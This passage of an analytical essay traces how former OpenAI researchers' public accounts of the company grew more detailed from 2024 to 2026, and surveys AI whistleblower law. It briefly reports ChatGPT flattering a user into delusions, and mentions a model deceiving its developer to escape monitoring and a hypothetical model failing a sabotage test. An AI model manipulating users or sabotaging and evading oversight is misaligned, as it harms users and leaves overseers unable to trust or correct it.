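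The alleged leak was a different document. NDTV quotes him as saying that he had written a brainstorming document on preparedness, safety and security, and had "shared that with three external researchers for feedback". He said he had removed anything confidential first. When he asked what the company considered secret in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. He replied that this was already public, and an earlier OpenAI announcement supports him. In July 2023, the company had said that the superalignment team would try to solve its problem within four years, or by mid-2027.

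He also said that a lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty to the company. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, he learned that the security memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. He said publicly that OpenAI had broken its 20% compute promise to the superalignment team, a claim that only unnamed sources had previously made to reporters.

Aschenbrenner's account included many checkable details from the start. He described first-hand the memo, its delivery to the board, the formal warning, the brainstorming document, the three researchers who received it, the line about 2027 and the lawyer's interview. OpenAI would have records of most of these, and the three researchers could confirm what they received. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that July that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many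 of his claims about its work. An outsider would find the motive for the firing hardest to check, and Aschenbrenner had an obvious interest in showing that the official reason was a pretext.

Like Kokotajlo, he had turned down the exit papers, and he gave up equity worth close to a million dollars by doing so. Neither man was under a non-disparagement clause when he first spoke, yet Kokotajlo published a single vague line, while the other man's account was full of documents and meetings. They probably just had different things to tell. The man who was fired could hardly describe his firing without mentioning specific events, whereas Kokotajlo had gradually lost trust in his managers, which can happen without any single incident to point to.

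### Saunders before the hearing

Until June the press did not know why Saunders had left, and Gizmodo wrote that it was "unclear why exactly he resigned". On 7 June, three days after signing the open letter, he appeared in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence* (2024). The Center announced that he was "breaking the silence" on what he had seen.

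Saunders returned to the subject on 3 July, together with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, on the Big Technology Podcast's *What the Ex-OpenAI Safety Employees Are Worried About* (2024). One topic was whether his team had seen "something secret and damning" or whether the problem was "a general cultural issue". Reporters afterwards picked out his remarks about culture. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, quoted him as saying he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI". He had hoped OpenAI would be more like the Apollo programme, which had enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home. Windows Central quoted his complaint that when OpenAI released things, its priorities were "more like a product company". Neither article mentions a particular release, meeting or security problem.

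Legal advice may be another reason former employees were speaking. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was representing 15 of them and examining "every legal option". People who aren't sure what a contract allows will probably say more after a lawyer has read it, even if the contract hasn't changed.

The next interview was with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry. Marcus wrote in *Scoop* that he had talked that summer to three people who had left OpenAI, and that almost everything they told him was off the record. Former employees were evidently saying things in private that they would not say in public. As Marcus summarized them, however, the private accounts were also rather general. The three said that OpenAI had broken promises and that they had lost faith in Altman and in the company's commitment to safety.

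Saunders agreed to go on the record in August. His main argument, about governance, was that a single person at the top of a company could decide to release a dangerous model over everyone else's objections, and that no law would prevent it. He didn't discuss unreleased products. Marcus added that although OpenAI had relaxed its non-disparagement terms, confidentiality agreements could still stop future whistleblowers from saying much of what they would need to.

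Around the end of August, Saunders published an essay, *Principles for the AGI Race*, in which he described an episode at OpenAI. The company was drafting its preparedness framework, a set of rules for measuring how dangerous a model is. The top risk level, "Critical", covered systems that could, for example, help someone create a new biological weapon able to kill millions. The first draft did not rule out releasing such a system. When the subject came up, a senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to release one.

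Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems at the "High" or "Critical" level unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made the commitment, and he credited it for that. He remained uneasy that the chief executive would make the final decision and could overrule the internal safety advisers. He added that many, and perhaps all, of the people who had spoken up in that discussion had since left.

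This is a first-hand account of a policy disagreement, and it involves a document that an outsider could in principle obtain. OpenAI published the finished framework in December 2023, so the argument took place no later than that. Saunders named neither the executive nor his own allies. The episode also makes OpenAI look better than his podcast remarks did, because the company eventually listened. Saunders would probably have left that out if he only wanted to damage his former employer.

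In the same essay he explained his earlier silence. He had planned "to mostly go quietly", to avoid causing problems for people who still thought it was worth staying at OpenAI. Then he received the exit agreement, which he said "broke my trust completely". By this account, concern for his colleagues would have kept him fairly quiet even without a contract, and the contract gave him a reason to speak out later. By the end of August, so many of those colleagues had resigned that much of his original reason for discretion was gone too.

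His explanation doesn't rule out the agreement as a cause of the "No comment" in May. He said he had received it, but he didn't say in the essay or at the hearing whether he signed it. His 60 days to sign ran out in mid-April, about three weeks before he posted. If he had refused, he would have been as free as Kokotajlo to say so, so his refusal to answer looks more like the behaviour of someone who had signed.

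### Saunders under oath

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses for the subcommittee hearing of 17 September: Saunders, Toner, Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) and David Evan Harris (formerly of Meta). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, put all four under oath.

In May, a reader of *William_S's quick takes* asked William_S about his motivation for posting, and he answered "No comment". Another reader asked why he had resigned and apparently got no reply. By the time of the hearing, he had discussed his reasons on a podcast and in his essay. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) gave them in one sentence, saying he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". This is no more specific than Kokotajlo's line of April, and it describes a belief that nobody can check.

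Other parts of Saunders's statement can be checked. He wrote that while he was at OpenAI there were long periods when security holes would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. When he read the statement aloud, he said "employees" instead of "engineers", which is a somewhat broader claim because OpenAI also employed many people who weren't engineers.

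Saunders had first-hand knowledge of his own access. He presumably inferred from his colleagues' permissions that hundreds of them could have done the same, though a researcher who managed a team would be in a good position to make that inference. He did not allege that anyone had stolen anything. Aschenbrenner had already said in June that OpenAI's security was poor, so Saunders's claim supports his, although the two had worked on the same team and may have discussed it. Saunders also named a model, estimated how many people could have done it, and said the danger came from inside the company as well as from foreign spies.

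Saunders also complained in the written text that the Superalignment team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He knew about the shortage from being on the team until February, but Leike had already made it public in May, and it was widely known that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Saunders didn't say what the resources were or give a figure for them.

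Much of the rest of his testimony was public knowledge or prediction. He told the senators that OpenAI's new model, o1, had reached gold-medal level in an international computer science competition he had trained for in high school, and that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced o1 a few days earlier. He also thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. This was a forecast rather than something he had witnessed, though his work at OpenAI may have informed it.

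By a simple count, the testimony was no more detailed than the May post. Leaving aside the resignation, it had about seven checkable details in 700 words: his three years at the company, the announcement of o1, o1's competition result, o1's use in planning biological work, the security holes, the end of his team and the struggle for resources. The post had seven in about 110 words. The subject did change, because the last three details in the testimony concerned how OpenAI had behaved and none in the post did.

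At the Senate hearing, Senator Blumenthal read out part of Leike's thread and asked whether the witnesses agreed. Saunders replied that Leike had been his manager for much of his time at OpenAI, and that the company wasn't ready for models that could help a novice build a biological weapon. When asked about whistleblowers, Saunders described the exit agreement, which Vox had published in May.

Saunders gave his most informative answer when Blumenthal asked whether companies reward staff for safety or for speed. According to Hendrix, he said that OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was therefore reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down or give them extra work. This might explain why the security holes lasted. He also said that the company would promise customers a release date and only then decide how much safety work to do. This was less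 new, because the lawmakers' August letter had already quoted another former employee, whom the Washington Post had interviewed in July, describing "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked for predictions of when AI would match people. Saunders said he had estimated at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, though it would probably take longer. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar things. Unlike his forecast, this was a factual claim, but he named none of these people.

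The table shows the main details about OpenAI from the essay and the hearing. Saunders may have mentioned some of them earlier on the podcasts, so the second column gives only the earliest written source.

| Detail | Earliest written source | First-hand | New to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft framework did not rule out releasing "Critical" systems | Essay, about the end of August | Yes | Apparently |
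| A senior executive asked whether he could imagine wanting to release one | Essay | Yes | Apparently |
| Security holes left GPT-4 open to theft by hundreds of staff | Written testimony, 17 September | Partly | Apparently |
| The team's leaders left after struggling for resources | Written testimony | Partly | No |
| OpenAI put "research velocity" ahead of security measures | Answers to senators | Yes | Apparently |
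| OpenAI set release dates before deciding on the safety work | Answers to senators | Unclear | No |

Questioning and the oath can explain only part of this. Saunders told the story of the executive's question in an essay, without being cross-examined, and his prepared text included the claim about GPT-4 before any senator spoke. The senators' questions did bring out "research velocity", but they were friendly and open-ended, unlike those in a deposition.

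His public criticism began within two weeks of OpenAI's letters, so the release from non-disparagement could explain when he started. It doesn't explain why he gave the details only three months later. It also couldn't have freed him to discuss security holes, which would surely count as confidential under the agreement he signed on joining. He mentioned them anyway, in the past tense and without technical specifics. Toner was more guarded at the same hearing. She told the senators that she would answer as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and her examples were incidents the press had already reported.

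Confidentiality may explain why much of Saunders's testimony was general. He didn't say when the "long periods" began or ended, and Blumenthal, whose questions prompted these answers, didn't ask him for a date. Nor did he say what the vulnerabilities were, whether he had reported them or who had fixed them. He said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" without naming a launch, and he cited no internal document. He may also have left out some details as an ordinary precaution, since describing vulnerabilities at a public hearing could help someone break into an AI company. An outsider would need OpenAI's access logs or another employee's account to test the claim about GPT-4.

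## Researchers who left after OpenAI dropped the terms, October 2024 to 2025

Most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had signed a non-disparagement clause, so the company's letters releasing them from it may explain why some later said more. People who left after that month should never have had the clause. If their accounts also grew more detailed, something else caused it, and that cause may have affected the earlier accounts too. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler are the best-documented of the later group. Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and then advised its executives on readiness for AGI. Adler worked on product safety and on testing models for dangerous abilities.

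### Their exit papers

When OpenAI released former staff from the clause in May 2024, it also told CNBC that it would drop the clause from its "standard departure paperwork". Brundage left in late October 2024 and Adler in mid-November, so both should have received the new version. But neither seems to have publicly described his departure papers, and the word "standard" leaves room for exceptions. A senior adviser like Brundage might have negotiated a mutual clause, the only kind OpenAI kept in force.

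These researchers' behaviour suggests that they were free to criticize OpenAI. Less than five months after he left, Brundage accused the company of rewriting its history, and Adler signed a court filing against it. Either act would have been reckless for someone bound by a clause like the old paragraph 14. They almost certainly still had confidentiality agreements, since OpenAI never offered to drop them.

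### Brundage on AGI readiness and GPT-2

In his last days as an employee, Brundage explained his decision at length in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted to be less biased and to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for companies to restrict what their researchers publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He did not name any paper that the company had held up. Fortune (2024) connected his complaint with an earlier dispute in which Sam Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI.

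He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. But he immediately added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different question. He also called OpenAI an exciting place to work and encouraged most people who had the chance to work there to take it.

An outsider could check perhaps fifteen claims in Miles Brundage's essay, most of them about his own career and about five about OpenAI's actions. He wrote that OpenAI was disbanding his AGI Readiness team, moving its economists under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and distributing the other members among other teams. He also wrote that OpenAI had offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and had promised not to review anything he published with that support. He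 hadn't decided whether to accept. Obsolete's *End of an Era* described the end of the team as the real news, "buried" in the post announcing his departure, and as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead.

Brundage wrote that he had already told the executives and the board what the gaps in OpenAI's readiness were, but he didn't tell his readers what they were. He may have left them out because of his confidentiality agreement, or because he was still on the payroll and Altman and Jason Kwon had both commented on drafts.

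In March 2025 he was much more critical. OpenAI had published a post about its approach to safety that looked back on GPT-2, a language model from February 2019. It had first withheld the full model, citing the risk of misuse, then released a partial version and, some months later, all of it. In the new post OpenAI described this as treating a model with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which it said made sense only if AGI would arrive in one sudden jump.

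Nolan (2025) reported Brundage's reply in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote on X that the GPT-2 launch was entirely consistent with OpenAI's current practice of releasing models step by step and learning from each step. He said that no part of it depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He liked most of the post he was answering but thought this passage put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

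Brundage had taken part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, so his account of the motive is first-hand, although he can't have known what every colleague privately expected. The reason OpenAI gave in 2019, concern about misuse, supports his account because misuse doesn't require AGI to arrive suddenly. His statement that security experts had expressed thanks may have been new to the public, but he didn't name any of them. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything.

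Between October and March, his tone hardened, but he added few facts, all of them from 2019. He only raised questions about the 2025 post itself, writing that if he still worked at OpenAI he would be asking why the company had written it that way. He was now outside the company and had said in October that he meant to keep engaging constructively with the industry, which gave him some reason not to tell stories about former colleagues.

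### Adler's posts, interview and essays

Adler first spoke publicly about leaving in late January 2025, about ten weeks after he left. In the posts quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development*, he said he had spent four years at the company, and he named the month he left and a few topics he had worked on. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quoted him calling the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". He was worried about the whole industry, and in the quoted posts he made no checkable claims about OpenAI's conduct.

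That spring Adler talked for about two hours with Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode titled *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. He told Labenz that he had joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it employed about 180 people. Within a week or so, his manager, Mira Murati, scheduled a meeting to tell him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. Others followed over the next two or three months. Adler had only a "secondhand" understanding of why they left, and he warned Labenz to treat it with caution.

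His job was to work out which uses of OpenAI's models the company should allow. At first OpenAI had no content policy and a very inaccurate filter. Later, when a competitor permitted some use without a safeguard, that became "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would permit it too. This is more informative than his January remark about a race because it describes how competition affected decisions about what to allow, though he didn't name a competitor or a specific decision.

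Adler also described a change in how people at OpenAI talked about the company. New staff used to hear that it was not just a research lab but a product company as well. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a safety off-site by saying that OpenAI was not just a product company but a research lab as well. Adler counted the people in the room who had worked at OpenAI before it had a commercial business, and he thought there were about four out of 60 or 70.

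He also said that information inside OpenAI had become so compartmentalized that even on the AGI Readiness team he sometimes couldn't tell which models were coming or what they would be able to do. If nobody inside a lab objects to something, he said, the more likely explanation is that they don't know about it. A former employee whose account stays vague may likewise have had little to reveal, whatever her contract allowed her to say.

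Adler thought that at least some of OpenAI's leaders would prefer safer choices but felt unable to make them while rivals raced ahead. He was much harsher about the company's opposition to SB 1047, the California safety bill, because he didn't believe OpenAI's claim that it preferred a federal law. He deferred to Jan Leike's thread on what had happened to the superalignment team.

In October 2025 Adler published two pieces about ChatGPT and mental health. For the first, he read a very long conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness. The chatbot had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Futurism noted that The New York Times had already told Brooks's story. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read. Adler's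 analysis was detailed, but he did it as an outsider, and anyone with the logs could have done the same.

The second piece was a New York Times essay, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* republished in reworded form. Altman had announced on 14 October that ChatGPT would let verified adults generate erotica, and that OpenAI had mitigated its users' mental health problems. Adler doubted that it had, and explained why with an episode from spring 2021. His team had found that a customer's text-based role-playing game was using OpenAI's model to produce sexual stories, some involving children. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were sexually explicit. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses because users were growing intensely attached to chatbots and the company had no safe way to manage that.

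The customer resembles AI Dungeon, a game that made the news in 2021 for the same problem, so the crisis was already public. The internal debate and the reason for the ban were less well known. The rest of the essay draws on public material. For instance, Adler pointed out that OpenAI had just published figures on signs of psychosis and suicidal thoughts among its users without earlier figures for comparison.

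| Detail that was new in the later account | Who and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 didn't depend on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly | Brundage, March 2025 | Inside knowledge |
| Security experts thanked OpenAI for that caution | Brundage, March 2025 | Inside knowledge |
| Competitors' looser rules affected what OpenAI allowed | Adler, May 2025 | Inside knowledge |
| About four of 60 or 70 people at a safety off-site predated the commercial business | Adler, May 2025 | Inside knowledge |
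| Safety staff sometimes didn't know which models were coming | Adler, May 2025 | Inside knowledge |
| How ChatGPT drew Brooks into his delusions, step by step | Adler, October 2025 | Brooks's logs |
| Why OpenAI banned erotica in 2021 | Adler, October 2025 | Inside knowledge |
| OpenAI could have tested a model for flattering its users for under $10 | Adler, October 2025 | Outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI's mental health figures lacked a baseline | Adler, October 2025 | Public data |

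Adler's account grew about as much as Saunders's had the year before, apparently without any clause being lifted in between. He gave most of the inside details in answer to Labenz's questions, and the story about erotica became relevant only when OpenAI reversed the policy. Many of the details were also several years old, which probably made them easier to share. Confidentiality terms as broad as those in OpenAI's old exit papers would cover nearly all of them on a strict reading, but he shared them anyway. This weakens the case that earlier leavers said more because they were released from non-disparagement terms, although the comparison covers only two people.

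Adler mentioned one deterrent unrelated to contracts. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly criticized the company, died in late 2024, and conspiracy theories about his death spread online. When Adler posted in January, some people advised him to declare publicly that he would never harm himself. He thought this unnecessary and told Labenz he had not feared that anyone in particular would hurt him. But he thought it very bad that people who might otherwise come forward had to consider such things.

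### The amicus brief of April 2025

Adler's largest public step came on 11 April 2025, when he and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge in California to accept an amicus brief in Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, was suing the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. The former employees opposed OpenAI's attempt to have the suit dismissed (MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025). Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, had represented former employees the year before.

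Goldman (2025) named the other eleven in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Four of them, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed the Right to Warn letter. The rest were Jeffrey Wu, Todor Markov, Rosie Campbell, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry and Neil Chowdhury. Most of the group had worked on safety or policy. The twelve worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*.

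Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit company that ran the business and capped its investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The new corporation would take full control of operations, and the nonprofit would keep shares and do charitable work.

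The signatories argued that this would break a promise many of them had relied on when they took the job. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* gives the fullest press account of their evidence. The signatories said OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people who worried about AI safety, and that some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because of it. They quoted Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". They also cited a company-wide meeting in late 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's oversight critical, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025).

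Much of the argument concerned the charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. In it the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The signatories argued that a company answering to shareholders could no longer credibly make that promise, because if a rival pulled ahead, the shareholders would want OpenAI to catch up, perhaps by cutting corners on safety.

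The Senate testimony and the charter were public, but the accounts of the meeting and the recruiting relied on inside knowledge. Adler's interview with Labenz supports both accounts to some extent. He said that OpenAI's interviewers had asked him which parts of the charter he agreed and disagreed with, and that he had found the promise to assist a rival inspiring. He also remembered managers talking about keeping to the mission after the Anthropic founders left, around the time of the meeting in the brief. As a signatory, Adler is not an independent witness, but he was describing his own job interview, and OpenAI could have contradicted him.

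The signatories had said little of this when they left. Kokotajlo and Saunders had written of losing confidence or faith in OpenAI, and Adler of the pace of AI development. Campbell's farewell message had thanked the company for supporting unusual policy research. Krueger, as The Decoder reported in 2024, had called for improvements in accountability, transparency and "the care with which we use our own technology". None of them had said much about nonprofit control. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI did not formally propose to give it up until December 2024. Until then, saying that Altman had told staff the nonprofit's oversight was critical would not have been an accusation, and in 2021 it would have been a compliment.

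For some signatories, though, the release of May 2024 probably mattered. Hilton explained that month that he had signed the old exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". If OpenAI had held him to it, signing a brief against the company would have put that equity at risk. Kokotajlo had never accepted the clause, and Adler presumably never received it. So the release may have allowed more people to sign, but it doesn't explain why the signatories chose this subject.

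### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, attached a three-page declaration signed under penalty of perjury. In it, he described how he had learned of the exit terms in 2024 and, according to Futurism, a company-wide meeting about the controversy. He wrote that the episode had convinced him that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to his staff about how much he knew.

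Markov concluded that if Altman had lied about the exit papers, he was probably lying about other important things, including his commitment to the charter. He now believed that OpenAI had used the charter as a "smoke screen", which attracted idealistic people without restraining the company's growth. The plan to restructure had further convinced him.

This contains very few new facts. Vox had published the papers with Altman's signature a year earlier, and they don't show that he had read the provision. Others could check what Altman said at the meeting, since many employees would have heard it and there may be a recording. The claim about his integrity is a judgement, and the claim about the charter is an inference from it. Swearing an oath doesn't make either claim more reliable, although it shows that Markov was willing to be held to his account of events.

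He had interests on both sides of the case. He worked for a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. On X he wrote that the filing had nothing to do with supporting Musk and that he wanted the nonprofit to keep control. Brundage and Leike did not sign the brief, though both had publicly criticized the restructuring. Leike wrote that it was "Not what I signed up for", but he appears to have added no facts to support that opinion.

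### OpenAI's reply and the judge's refusal

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It told reporters that "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that Anthropic, where some of the signatories now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. Adler thought this was "hiding the ball". The signatories' complaint was that the nonprofit would lose control of OpenAI, and nobody had claimed that it would cease to exist. OpenAI had a fairer point in suggesting that signatories who worked at Anthropic were being hypocritical, but Anthropic had never told its recruits that a nonprofit would control it.

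Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that nine former employees signed a letter to state officials less than two weeks after the brief. They called the restructuring a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit mission.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She explained in a footnote to her order on the motions to dismiss that it contained factual assertions and did not help the court understand the legal issues. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so additional facts from outsiders do not help. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode Justice, an advocacy group, when she was deciding whether to block the restructuring temporarily. Evidence and the public interest are relevant to that kind of decision.

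The brief therefore failed partly because its details about meetings and recruiting promises, though interesting to an outside reader, were too specific for a friend-of-the-court filing. Such facts generally count in a lawsuit only if a witness swears to them and answers the other side's questions, as Campbell eventually did at the trial.

OpenAI changed its plan in early May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. Labenz, who had recorded his interview with Adler before the news, thought the change looked like a clear win for the signatories. He was surprised that reactions among them and other OpenAI watchers ranged from cautious optimism to open cynicism, and that some suspected the company of playing word games.

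## Whistleblower laws and subpoenas, 2024 to 2026

Lawmakers have tried to make it safer for AI employees to speak, which might explain why some accounts became more detailed. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate for certain reports, called protected disclosures. A report usually qualifies only if it concerns a listed kind of wrongdoing and goes to a listed recipient. An employee may be protected when telling a regulator about a danger but not when publishing the same facts in an essay. So a law could have freed a former researcher to give a more detailed public account only if it was already in force, covered former employees and protected public statements.

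### The law in 2024 and the complaint to the SEC

In 2024, employees of American companies had little protection if they warned about a danger that broke no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Private-sector protections apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. California's general law, for example, protected employees who reported to a government agency or testified before a public body holding an inquiry, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that their information revealed a violation of the law.

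A 2016 federal trade secrets law has the same limit. It lets anyone, including a former employee, disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had a stronger rule about contracts. Since 2011, its Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects former employees as well as current ones, and the SEC has applied it to privately held companies. In 2023 it fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing employees go to the authorities but made them give up any whistleblower award.

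In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had written to SEC chair Gary Gensler, asking him to investigate the company's contracts. They complained that OpenAI made staff waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

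Paragraph 5 of the published exit agreement supports the complaint about awards but seems to contradict the one about prior consent, unless the whistleblowers meant another contract, such as the confidentiality agreement that staff signed on joining. The SEC seems never to have announced a penalty. A ruling against OpenAI would have given former employees a clearer right to talk to the SEC about securities violations, but no right to tell a journalist about a safety test.

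### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first American law with whistleblower protections written for frontier labs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. By then Kokotajlo, Saunders, Brundage and Adler had all given their more detailed accounts. If anything, accounts like theirs influenced the law. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the protections as a response to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

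The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety researchers would usually qualify, but an engineer who found a problem by chance might not. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

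Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the amendments for narrowing who was eligible. The criticism is fair, but "illusion" is too strong because the law leaves the older California protection in place, and employees outside the category can still use it to report violations of SB 53. The law doesn't mention former employees.

To be protected under SB 53, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident that involves a listed kind of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

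SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law, as well as those who disclose catastrophic risks. Sayidali and colleagues overlook the protection for reporting violations when they write that the law covers safety disclosures only if the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer at a large developer can now report a violation if her employer skips a safety test it committed to in its framework, whereas in 2024 a skipped test gave her no violation to report.

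A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't specify whether a congressional committee counts as a federal authority. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, outside researchers or the public.

Her report to the attorney general, including any checkable details, will also stay out of public view because SB 53 exempts it from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must send the governor and legislature an anonymized yearly summary of such reports.

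Companies may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and they must notify covered employees of their rights. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who reports a concern gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. Luskin (2025) praised the channel and the notices, despite titling the article *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

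An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees because outsiders can rarely establish why a company fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. SB 53 probably wouldn't help her, because child safety concerns like hers don't normally meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

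In the invented Northgate case, a researcher's model, Heron, failed a sabotage test. If she reasonably believed that the failures posed a catastrophic risk, her memo to Dana Ruiz, the head of safety, would count as a protected report, as would a letter to the attorney general. The essay she published a year after leaving would not, even if she copied every sentence from the memo.

### The federal bill

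On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with senators from both parties. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It would protect good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring proof that anyone had broken the law or setting a minimum number of potential deaths.

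The bill also covers an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal AI technology. Under its text, a whistleblower could report one to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. William Saunders's Senate testimony about OpenAI's security holes closely fits this definition, but he gave it eight months before Grassley introduced the bill.

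The bill's ban on retaliation extends to "post-employment" terms, which could matter greatly to people who hold equity. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. If the bill had been law, a company would probably have broken it by cancelling a former employee's units, or shutting her out of share sales, because she had gone to a regulator. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would bar companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, as paragraph 20 of OpenAI's agreement did. The bill would not protect someone who took the same information to a newspaper.

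The bill stalled. BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, shows no action after the bill was introduced and referred to a committee on the same day. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. At the start of October 2026, no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers was in force.

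### Europe and New York

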